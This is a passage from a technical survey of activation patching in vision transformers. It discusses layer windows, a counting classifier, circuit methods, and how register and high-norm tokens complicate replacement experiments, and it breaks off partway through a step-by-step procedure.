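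The difference between the two runs after layer $\ell$ is a sum of the difference at the input and one difference for each attention and MLP output so far:

$$z_\ell^{\text{source}} - z_\ell^{\text{target}} = \Delta x + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\right) .$$

After 24 layers, the sum has 49 terms. Replacing one output removes one term directly and changes later terms only to the extent that later layers respond to the new state.

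*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* ran this replacement for every attention and MLP part of the three encoders, using 100 images for each of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Its $M$ was the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones.

| Model | Where replacing one output recovered the most |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The first MLP, mostly for blur and digital damage; attention at mid-depth and at the end for most kinds |
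| Ovis2-4B | Attention at mid-depth; the MLPs of the final blocks |
| InternVL3-2B | Small amounts across the mid-depth blocks |

No single output recovered more than about half of the gap, except the last MLP in the encoder of Ovis2-4B, which recovered nearly all of it. That MLP supplies most of the length of its block's output vector, so replacing its output comes close to replacing the whole residual stream. In InternVL3-2B, restoring early outputs on their own made the answers worse for some kinds of damage. Restoring an attention output this way adds an undamaged output to a damaged stream, which happens in neither run.

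The paper describes the recovered share as an upper limit on what any correction at that place could achieve, because it considers the undamaged activation the best possible correction. That is too strong. A correction could also make up for the damage in the rest of the stream. If the experimenter set the attention output to

$$a_\ell^{\text{source}} + \left(z_{\ell-1}^{\text{source}} - z_{\ell-1}^{\text{target}}\right) ,$$

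the sum would equal the undamaged state and the restored effect would be 1 at every layer. The measured share limits only those corrections that return the output to its own undamaged value.

### Windows of layers

A replaced token does not keep its new content for long. Suppose an experimenter replaces a blue cup's tokens with a red cup's after layer 4 but leaves some tokens at the rim unchanged. In layer 5, the replaced tokens attend to the rim tokens and take in some of their blue content. A few layers later, they may hold a mixture of both colours. The class token may also have taken in colour information from the blue cup before the replacement.

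Replacing the same positions at several consecutive layers, called a window, counteracts both problems. When the experimenter replaces the residual stream, the last replacement in the window overwrites the earlier ones, which then affect the result only through information that attention has already carried to other tokens. If the patch set contains every token, there are no other tokens, and the window gives the same result as the last replacement alone. When the experimenter replaces attention or MLP outputs, each replaced output adds to the stream, so the changes accumulate.

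Replacing the cup's residual stream after each of layers 4 to 7 leaves the cup tokens in the same state after layer 7 as replacing it after layer 7 alone. The difference between the two effects therefore measures the influence of the information that attention carries from the cup to the class token and the rest of the image in layers 5 to 7.

The drawback of replacing a window of layers is that the effect can only be attributed to the group as a whole. Zhang and Nanda compared windows with single layers in GPT-2 XL, a language model, on prompts that ask for facts such as the city where a landmark stands. They restored MLP outputs at the last word of the subject, either in several adjacent layers at once or in one layer at a time, and then summed the single-layer effects over the same layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the output measure, the peak effect of the joint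 replacement was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Across the corruption methods and output measures they tried, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

They suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from flowing in between the replaced layers, or that several layers may together perform a computation that none can do alone. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only when the single effects are small. But in the experiment by Liu, Zhong and colleagues described earlier, restoring groups of layers together had only about a third of the summed effect of restoring them separately.

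*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), a study of language models that do arithmetic without writing out the steps, uses a similar procedure. Replacing single hidden states had only marginal effects, so the experimenters used 2 × 2 windows. They avoided larger windows because they might exaggerate how localised the effects were.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* checks whether replacing windows of several layers changes the conclusions. Its pairs of bar charts differ in one respect, such as the height of a bar or which colour the legend assigns to a series. In single-layer replacements, the legend's tokens lost their effect at an earlier layer than those on the bar and the axis. Windows of two and four layers restored more of the answer, but the legend still lost its effect first. However, a four-layer window leaves the exact layer of each transition uncertain.

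To learn where the legend information went, the experimenters used two replacements in one run. They first restored the legend's tokens at an early layer. At a deeper layer, they reset the prompt tokens that name the series to their values from the unmodified target run, and measured the loss:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{legend restored}} - R_{\text{legend restored, series tokens reset}} .$$

They picked both layers on 100 questions and measured the loss on 400 others from different charts. Resetting the words that name the series weakened the legend's effect, and resetting control positions had much smaller effects, so part of the legend's influence passed through those words. In a classifier, an experimenter could replace an object's tokens at an early layer and reset the class token at a later one to test how much of the object's evidence had reached the class token by that layer.

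### CAAP's layer sweep

CAAP, the attribution method that copies a small neighbourhood of tokens into a blank image, uses a long window, from the first layer to two thirds of the depth. To choose the cutoff, Izadi and colleagues replaced the tokens in layer 1 only, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on up to layer 23, in four large vision transformers. They scored the maps from each window by insertion and deletion.

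Scores were best at an intermediate cutoff in all four models. Background content enters in late layers, and Izadi and colleagues point out that early layers supply only simple features with little evidence for a class. They set the cutoff at $\lceil 2L/3 \rceil$ for a model with $L$ layers, which is layer 16 of 24 or layer 8 of 12, and describe it as close to the best value for every model. If they used the same images to choose the cutoff and to compare CAAP with other methods, the comparison slightly favours CAAP.

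Their explanation comes from measurements of attention. For a token $i$ on an object $O$, they compared the average attention weight on tokens of the same object with the average weight on all others:

$$\text{mean}_{j \in O}\,[\alpha_{ij}] \;-\; \text{mean}_{j \notin O}\,[\alpha_{ij}] .$$

The difference grew in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then shrank as attention from the object to the background increased. A token's vector should therefore represent its object best in the middle layers.

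Average attention per token can hide how much content comes from the background. If 16 object tokens had an average weight of 0.02 and 180 background tokens an average weight of 0.0035, the object would look far more prominent, but the background would receive 63% of the attention and the object 32%. The attention curves coincide with the sweep, but this does not prove that background content causes the drop. One test would be to block attention from object tokens to the background in the late layers of the source run and then extend the cutoff.

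A cumulative sweep also can't show which layers produce the gain. Moving the cutoff from 12 to 13 copies a later state from the photograph, but it also adds one more layer in which the class token attends to the copied tokens. A sliding window of fixed width would keep the number of layers constant.

### A classifier that counts

An experiment on a smaller model shows in more detail which tokens matter at which depth. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 32-pixel patches, to count 1 to 10 objects in an image. They drew 100 images for each count and used three quarters of them for training. The objects were black squares that filled one patch and black rectangles that filled three, so every patch was entirely black or empty. By the end of training, the model counted the objects correctly in all training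 and test images.

In the basic experiment, one image shows a square A and a rectangle B, and the other shows only A, in the same place. Copying by grid index is therefore correct at every position. Huang and Chang replaced activations one layer at a time and recorded the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1".

| Tokens replaced | Source image | Target image | Change in the count | Where it worked |
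|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
| Empty patches, copied onto B | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
| Object A | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| Object A | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| Class token | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | Last layers |
| Class token | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | Last layers |

In the early layers, the replacement acts like an edit of the picture. Adding B's tokens adds an object, and overwriting them with empty ones removes it. In the middle layers, A's token transfers information about the other image's count.

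Copying A from the one-object image into the two-object run changed the answer to 1, even though B's three tokens still came from the two-object image. This is the more surprising of the two results for A, because B's tokens should have kept the answer at 2 if every object token held a copy of the total.

Huang and Chang also tested images with more objects and reported the same general patterns over 20 image pairs. The table shows the cases they describe in detail, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

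| Source image | Target image | Tokens copied | Count after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 2 squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 at layers 7–8, never 3 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, 1 square | 2, never 3 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares (3) | 2 squares (2) | Both squares | 3 at layers 6–9 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 at layers 6–8, 1 at layers 9–11 |
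| Rectangle, 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, 1 square | 3 at layers 6–7, 2 at layer 8, 1 at layers 9–11 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, 2 squares | Never 4 |

Copying a square onto an empty patch adds an object, which could by itself raise the count by one. This could explain the count of 2 in the second row, but not the count of 3 in the fifth, where the target had one object and received only one more. The copied tokens must have contained some information about the objects that were still missing.

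The count often fell short of the source's. Huang and Chang conclude that object tokens in the middle layers contain imprecise information about the total. Alternatively, the background tokens and the class token may still have held the target's count and lowered the answer. Replacing all the patch tokens at layer 7 would help distinguish these explanations. If the count then reached 4, the missing part of the count would have been in the background tokens.

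#### What the probes found

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. Accuracy from the class token was low in the early layers and passed 90% by the middle ones. Accuracy from an object token rose steadily in the middle layers and passed 90% only in the last ones. The tokens that best predicted the count were therefore often not the ones whose replacement changed the answer. Replacing object tokens changed the answer in the middle layers, where probe accuracy on them was still low, but not in the last layers, where it was high.

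Part of this mismatch may come from the measurements. A probe had to tell ten counts apart, while the basic replacement experiment needed only enough information to separate 1 from 2. The probes also had little training data, with one 768-dimensional token per category from each of 750 images, so low accuracy on new images can reflect overfitting as well as missing information. A probe trained to separate only the two counts in a pair would be a fairer comparison.

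The study covers one checkpoint of one model, and its images contain only black shapes aligned with the patch grid. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, found a feature in the first layer of a vision transformer that responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner is aligned with the grid, but not when it is split across patches. A model could therefore represent objects that cross patch borders differently in its early layers, and the layers at which their tokens matter could shift.

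### Why a class-token replacement can look null at mid-depth

In a classifier that reads only the final class token, the architecture determines the result of replacing that token at either end of the network. Before the first layer, the class token is the same for every image, so replacing it with another image's changes nothing. After the last layer, it alone determines the output, so replacing it gives the other image's output.

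| Tokens replaced | Restored effect before the first layer | Restored effect after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 1 |
| All patch tokens | 1 | 0 |

The counting model is therefore not unusual in having inert object tokens after the last layer. The experiment can show at which layer they become inert. In the four-object example, the rectangle had already lost its effect by layer 9, with two layers remaining.

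The probes show that the class token in the middle layers of the counting model contains the count, yet replacing it there did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information from the patch tokens into the class token at that depth. After layer $\ell$, the class token $c$ continues to collect updates:

$$c_L = c_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k .$$

Each update $u_k$ depends on the patch tokens, and these still come from the target image.

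In an invented example, the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1" is +4 in the two-object run and −4 in the one-object run. The class token after layer 6 accounts for +1 or −1 of this difference, and layers 7 to 12 add the remaining +3 or −3 from the patch tokens, in updates assumed not to depend on the class token itself. Replacing the one-object run's class token after layer 6 with the one from the two-object run gives $1 - 3 = -2$. The model still answers "1", and the restored effect is $(-2+4)/(4+4) = 0.25$. A probe could still separate the two counts perfectly at layer 6, because one run has +1 and the other −1. If the class token accounted for 3.5 of the 4 points after layer 10, the same replacement there would give $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$, an effect of 0.875. Counting only flipped answers would show no effect at layer 6 and a full effect at layer 10.

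The null result also has a second reading. By the relation between the two directions given earlier,

$$E_{\text{restoring}}(\text{class token}) = 1 - E_{\text{corrupting}}(\text{all patch tokens}) .$$

If replacing the class token has no effect, then replacing all the patch tokens in the other direction switches the output completely. A null result at mid-depth means that the patch tokens still determine the answer at that layer, even when the class token contains a different count.

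The probe may have picked up a trace of the count that later layers never use. To test this, the experimenter could insert the source's class token at layer 6 and block its attention to the patch tokens in all later layers. If the model then gave the source's count, the class token would have contained it in a usable form. The experimenter would also need to apply the same blocking to the unmodified source run as a control, because the model normally runs with those later updates.

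For object masks, a null result in a late layer may only mean that the class token has already collected the evidence. Replacing the object's tokens and the class token together at that layer would show whether the class token was missing from the patch set. However, the class token carries evidence from the whole image, so a large joint effect can't be attributed to the object alone.

### Models that average their patch tokens

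Some classifiers have no class token and average the final patch tokens instead. With $N$ patch tokens and a linear classifier, the logit difference is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w^{\top} z_i + b ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from the classifier's weights. If the experimenter copies a set $A$ between equal grid indices after the last layer, the restored effect is

$$E(A) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w^{\top}\left(z_i^{\text{source}} - z_i^{\text{target}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w^{\top}\left(z_i^{\text{source}} - z_i^{\text{target}}\right)} .$$

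At this point the effects of separate tokens add up exactly, so any redundancy or threshold must come from earlier layers. The average effect of a single token is $1/N$ of the total, or about 0.5% for 196 patch tokens, but individual tokens can have much larger or negative effects. If a normalisation step follows the averaging, the effects add up only approximately.

Pairing also stops mattering after the last layer. For a fixed set of source tokens to copy and target tokens to overwrite, every pairing gives the same average. Shuffling a cup's tokens at that layer therefore can't distinguish a good correspondence map from a bad one, so the shuffled control is useful only in earlier layers.

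In a model that does not read its output from a class token, object tokens can affect the output until the end, whereas in a class-token model they lose their effect by the last layers. A layer-by-layer comparison of the two kinds of model will therefore show a difference in the last layers even if both processed the image identically until then.

Averaging also changes which differences between two images reach the output. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* averaged the projected image tokens of the three vision-language models and trained a linear classifier on the averages to recognise five types of scene. Damage to the images lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%. Shifting and rescaling each dimension of the averaged vectors to match the mean and spread for undamaged images brought accuracy back to 84.0%.

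Applying the same kind of correction to every image token recovered almost none of the accuracy the language models lost on their questions. Most of the damage differed from token to token within an image. Averaging the tokens cancels much of that variation and leaves a shift common to different images, but the language model receives each token separately.

The accuracies are probably too high because the scene labels came from clustering the undamaged activations of the same images. The two tests also used different tasks. Still, adding one shared vector to all tokens may change the answer of a classifier that averages them but fail to do so in a vision-language model with a similar encoder.

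### Circuits that leave out the tokens

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of a particular behaviour. Researchers who look for circuits in vision transformers have many possible connections to consider, because a feature in one token may influence a feature in any other. With 197 tokens, each pair of features in adjacent layers has up to $197^2 = 38{,}809$ possible connections between tokens.

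Kim and colleagues avoid this by ignoring positions. Their residual replacement model describes a prediction through features in the residual stream. They build a circuit as follows.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, so that a few features describe each token.
2. Average the activation of each feature over all the tokens of the image.
3. In the last layer, keep the few features that contribute most to the logit of the class.
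4. In the layer before, keep the features with the strongest estimated influence on those, and continue back to the first layer.

They estimate the influence with attribution patching and correct the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. They average over tokens because many tokens contain similar features, and argue that interactions between such tokens add little information. Averaging also cuts the computation by a factor of about 200, to a few seconds per image. A connection between two layers then summarises all the attention and MLP computation between them.

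The circuits reproduce much of the models' behaviour. Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the class logit that the model recovers when it keeps only the circuit's features. Across circuits of different sizes, faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet photographs averaged 94.1% for a supervised vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with 27 to 30% for randomly chosen features.

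A circuit of this kind needs no correspondence map. Kim and colleagues compared the circuits of different photographs of the same class without matching any positions, and found that they became more similar in the later layers. They also identified a graffiti feature in the circuit for "freight car" and similar misleading features for six other classes. Removing such features raised a score that measures how well the model distinguishes real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

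The averaging loses the location of the evidence. Two photographs with the same cup in different corners could have nearly the same circuit, and a feature active on two of 197 tokens almost disappears in the average. Some location information remains because certain features respond only to particular rows, columns or patches. Kim and colleagues traced how these combine into a feature for the left side of an object.

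They also acknowledge that their method captures the roles of attention and the MLP only indirectly. It could probably identify count-related features in Huang and Chang's model, but it could not show the count moving from the object tokens to the class token, because it doesn't keep the tokens separate.

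## Register tokens and high-norm patches

In many large vision transformers, a few patch tokens carry little information about their own patches. They usually lie on plain background such as sky or wall, and their norms are about ten times those of other patch tokens. Given just one of them, a simple classifier can often identify what the whole image shows. Replacing such a token as if it represented a piece of sky may change the model's information about the entire image. These tokens may also be at different grid indices in the source and target images.

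### Rare, long and mostly in the background

Darcet and colleagues discovered high-norm tokens after an object-discovery method worked well with DINO's features but badly with those of its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the image, and the tokens at those spots had output vectors with unusually large norms (lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150. The distribution had two peaks, so a cut-off of 150 separated the two groups cleanly.

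High-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours at the input, where the model loses little by discarding a patch, and were more common near the border of the image than in the centre. At some grid positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm.

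Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the tokens contain. The first three rows of the table concern information about the token's own patch, and the other rows give the percentage accuracy in classifying the whole image.

| Probe | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid position exactly right (%) | – | 41.7 | 22.8 |
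| Average distance from the right position | – | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | – | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet classes | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Bird species | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |

High-norm tokens did better than ordinary ones on all 14 classification datasets, but the margin ranged from 2 points on the scene dataset Places205 to 74 on cars. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process global information.

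*Vision Transformers Need Registers* addresses high-norm patch tokens by training models with register tokens. In DINOv2-L, one register removed the visible spots, but the paper uses four because classification improved slightly with more. High-norm tokens then occurred only among the registers. On the aircraft dataset, a probe on a register classified 71.1% of images correctly, close to the 73.3% for a high-norm patch token in the model without registers. Ordinary patch tokens predicted their own positions about equally well in both models (65.8% with registers, 66.3% without), so the registers held the global information instead, and the ordinary tokens changed little.

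Siméoni and colleagues saw high-norm patch tokens again when they scaled DINOv3 to 7 billion parameters. Adding four register tokens eliminated them, but adding a learned bias to the attention scores instead left some in place.

### Register neurons

Adding trained registers means training a new model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to move the high norms within an existing model. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, the high-norm vectors appeared after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active at these positions across 1,000 images. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and move the high norms by controlling them.

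1. Run the model on many images and mark the patch tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for this model).
2. For each MLP neuron in the layers before the long vectors appear, average the activation over the marked positions. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
3. In a new run, take each register neuron's highest activation over all tokens, copy it to a chosen token, and set the neuron to zero at every other token.

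The chosen token then becomes the high-norm token and the class token attends to it, while the original high-norm tokens return to ordinary norms. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons does not have this effect, even when the register neurons' high activations are copied into them. DINOv2-L behaves similarly, with high-norm tokens appearing at layer 17.

The chosen position can also lie outside the image. A test-time register is an extra token, initially all zeros, that receives the register neurons' activations. In DINOv2-L, probes on this token and on a high-norm patch token both classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a token from the middle of the image. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% with the test-time register. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered it by about 20%, so the model needs high norms at some position.

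Jiang and colleagues also moved high-norm activations onto written words. CLIP can be fooled by a label stuck on an object, and the misleading word determined its answer on 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. Moving the activations onto the word's patches reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%). Turning a patch token into a high-norm token therefore removes its local content from the rest of the computation. A replacement that puts a high-norm source token onto the target's object probably both brings in the source's global information and hides the part of the object that was there.

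### Which findings hold in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more models. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2, but several did not generalise to the other models.

High-norm tokens appeared in large models and in much smaller ones, such as OpenCLIP-B and the supervised model DeiT3-S. The norms were even higher in OpenCLIP-B than in the larger OpenCLIP-H. The original DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 had no high-norm tokens.

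Attention artefacts also did not always have high norms. In DINOv2-L, a patch could dominate the class token's attention without having an unusually high norm at the output. This may be due to the layer at which norms were measured. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-L drops in the last layer, so they identified high-norm tokens one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output and could have missed tokens whose norms were high until the last layer.

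In the giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, high-norm tokens lay on patches similar to their neighbours. This was barely true of Swin-S and not true of PVT-b2, which are both hierarchical transformers that process the image at several resolutions. The probes for local and global information also gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy in per cent for ordinary tokens and for the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model.

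| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: top 2% | ImageNet class: ordinary | ImageNet class: top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

The classification advantage holds for the first three models. The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-G, because ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M contain little of it. Pixels were harder to reconstruct from the high-norm tokens in all four non-hierarchical models.

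The 98th-percentile rule marks 2% of tokens as high-norm in every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens. An experimenter who applies the rule without looking at the norm distribution will therefore find "high-norm tokens" even in models that have no such group.

The reassessment could test registers only in DINOv2, the one family with released versions both with and without them. Registers removed the artefacts from the attention maps and slightly raised ImageNet accuracy in all four model sizes, from 86.90% to 87.29% in the largest.

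### Replacing registers and high-norm tokens directly

The probes show that registers and high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, but not whether the model uses it. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced all four registers after every block in small and base versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. As replacements they used zeros, the average register activation at that layer, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers of other images in the same batch. The last replacement is activation patching with an arbitrary source image. The table gives results for the small models in per cent.

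| Registers replaced with | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not replaced | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers caused large losses, while every plausible replacement kept the results within about one point. The base models showed the same pattern. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the models need register-like activations at those positions but not the exact values for the current image. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the results by at most one point in the small models, so losing four tokens is generally harmless and the damage comes from zeros at the register positions.

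This is good evidence that copying registers from another image is harmless for such tasks, and that zeroing them reveals little about what they contain. Registers could still matter in some cases, because average accuracy over thousands of images could hide an effect on particular image pairs. The tests also used models that are small by current standards, and high-norm patch tokens in a giant model may have more influence.

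Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders at layer 8 of the small DINOv2, with and without registers, on the registers and on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms. Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity of the model's representations to the original ones by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the high-norm tokens.

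Neither number is easy to interpret. Removing the five least active register features had nearly the same effect (47.05%), so the damage doesn't depend on which features are removed. The intervention also replaces each token with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and for registers the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original vectors. Inserting the reconstruction with all features intact would show how much of the drop comes from reconstruction error. Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. both found no high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2, so the 0.31% describes ordinary tokens with somewhat larger norms than the rest.

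Varma and colleagues also replaced registers with averages, one at a time. Replacing one register changed the similarity by about 0.01, and replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. They interpret this as a safety margin of one register, which would be threshold dependence. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers of the same small model with averages in every block, and the patch tokens kept a similarity of 0.959. The two experiments replaced registers in different layers and may have computed the average differently. The threshold is doubtful until someone explains why the results differ.

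Masking is the most informative intervention on high-norm patch tokens. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP ViT-L/14, which has about two or three such tokens per image. They masked the most prominent one from layer 9 and ran the model on to layer 13. A previously ordinary token then developed a high norm and drew attention instead. When they masked that token too, another replaced it, and the replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order.

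Corrupting a single high-norm token before or during the layers where it forms may thus have no visible effect, because another token in the sequence, at a position the experimenter did not touch, compensates for it. If the token is replaced after the high norms have formed, a substitute may have less opportunity to develop, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

### When the two images have them in different places

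Suppose the source image shows a red cup and the target image a blue one, in the same place against plain walls. Both cups cover the same patches, so copying tokens by grid index matches them correctly. But the source run has a high-norm token at row 0, column 5, and the target run has one at row 2, column 0. The effect of replacing a single token therefore depends on which run, if either, has a high-norm token at that index.

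| Token in the source | Token in the target | Effect of copying by index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Replaces the content of one patch, as intended |
| High-norm | Ordinary | Adds a second global store, taken from the source |
| Ordinary | High-norm | Overwrites the target's global store with plain wall |
| High-norm | High-norm | Exchanges one global store for the other |

The mismatch affects few positions, but results there are easy to misread. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 256 patch tokens, of which about six (2.37%) are high-norm. If the high-norm positions in the two images were independent, a sweep over single tokens would add a high-norm token at about six positions and overwrite one at about six others, roughly 5% of the grid. Because high-norm tokens tend to appear near the border, some of these positions would coincide.

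A patch of wall could then appear to matter for the colour of the cup. If the source's high-norm token encodes that the photograph shows a red cup, copying it may push the answer towards "red", and a map of the effects will have a bright spot on the wall. The probes on aircraft and cars make this plausible. The experiments of Parodi and colleagues suggest the effect may be small, since the models they tested performed equally well with registers from a different image. None of the studies described here copied a high-norm patch token from one image to another and measured a restored effect.

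Kumar S and colleagues found influential tokens outside the described object. Recording the norms of the top-ranked tokens could be worthwhile. If the ones outside the object had high norms, the evidence would have been in tokens that store global information, and their positions on the grid would mean little.

Matching by features doesn't avoid the problem either. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) compared the highest-norm register across images in a model trained with registers and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. A nearest-neighbour search would pair such tokens with each other whatever the images show. This may be the best pairing for tokens that store global information, but the search can't determine which of six such tokens in one image corresponds to which of six in the other.

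The same work found that these tokens do contain information about their own image, despite the high similarity. If two vectors share a component of length 500 and each has its own unrelated component of length 17, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{500^2}{500^2 + 17^2} \approx 0.9988 .$$

A component of length 17 can hold a lot of information but have little effect on the similarity between two high-norm tokens because of the part they share. A high similarity is therefore no reason to skip the replacement.

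### How a vector's length affects attention

Before each attention step, a normalisation step rescales every token:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Multiplying a token by a positive constant $c$ leaves the result unchanged, so making a vector longer doesn't by itself change the attention scores in the next layer. It does change how strongly the token responds to what later layers add. If a layer adds an update $u$,

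$$\text{LN}(c\,x + u) = \text{LN}(x + u/c) .$$

An update of a given size has a tenth of the influence on a vector ten times as long. A high-norm token copied into the target run is therefore likely to keep its source content for many layers, while an ordinary token soon mixes with its surroundings. The first few updates can overwrite a very short vector.

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of effect in vision-language models. They studied "visual spikes", image tokens that become extremely large on a few fixed channels inside the language model. In InternVL3.5-8B, they took a block of 5 × 5 image tokens, about 10% of the image, and scaled its vectors to a tenth of their length before the language model received them. The spike moved into the block wherever they placed it. The edit also reduced the component these tokens share with the rest of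 the image, and either change could have contributed.

Masking an object by replacing its tokens with zeros or unusually short vectors could therefore create a new spike on the object. An average of many image tokens is a safer replacement because it retains the shared component, though whether it can move a spike is untested.

Adding or removing a high-norm token changes the class token's attention to every other token, because attention weights sum to one. Suppose a high-norm token receives 30% of the class token's attention, close to the 29.1% that Parodi and colleagues measured for the four registers of the small DINOv3 together. If a replacement inserts a second token with the same score, the two receive 46% between them, and the share of all other tokens drops from 70% to 54%. If a replacement removes the only high-norm token, the share of the others rises from 70% to nearly 100%. In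 both cases the class token's attention to the cup changes although the cup's tokens stay the same.

Long vectors also distort averages. An experimenter who copies the mean of a source set onto a target set, as in the method for objects of unequal size, might include one token of length 500 along with twelve of length 50. Even if the twelve all pointed the same way, their sum would have length 600, so the long token would supply nearly half the total.

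### Positions that change with small edits

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 25 vision-language models on 300 photographs each. Ten models formed visual spikes, on between 1.7% and 100% of the photographs, and fifteen formed none. In those ten, common types of image damage often created a spike or moved it to a different token, and less often removed one. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, which is invisible to a person, could create or remove spikes in nine of the ten. In one InternVL3.5-14B example, such a change raised the largest image-token activation from 204 to 19,628 times the typical magnitude, but the model's answer, "cheese", did not change.

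A photograph and its noisy copy may thus have spikes at different indices, even though every object is in the same place in both. As assumed earlier, matching by grid index suits such pairs for what the patches show, but it may not suit them for these tokens. The results concern the language model's layers, and how often noise or blur moves the high-norm tokens of an image encoder remains to be measured.

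The count also depended on the criterion for a spike. A widely used rule compares a token's largest spike channel with the token's own average magnitude, and it marked 83 to 100% of image tokens in 21 of the 25 models. The stricter rule of Ngnawé and colleagues, which requires that channel to be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude over all tokens and channels in the layer, marked at most 1% of tokens.

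Random controls can include high-norm tokens. If six of 256 tokens are high-norm, a random set of 20 includes at least one 39% of the time, and a random set of 40 does so 64% of the time. Object masks rarely include high-norm tokens, which lie in the background, so the control differs from the main experiment in more than location. How much this matters depends on the intervention. About a fifth of Neo and colleagues' random sets for LLaVA 1.5 would have included a high-norm token, but replacing these tokens had almost no effect in that model, so their control is probably sound.

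### A procedure for replacement experiments

The following steps separate the effects of high-norm tokens from those of ordinary patches.

1. In both runs, record the norm of every patch token after every layer, and plot the distribution. If it has a separate upper group, set the cut-off between the groups and flag the tokens above it. If it has no such group, flag none. The cut-off depends on the model: Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 150 for DINOv2-L.
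2. List the flagged grid indices for the source and target runs side by side, and mark those that fall within the patch set.
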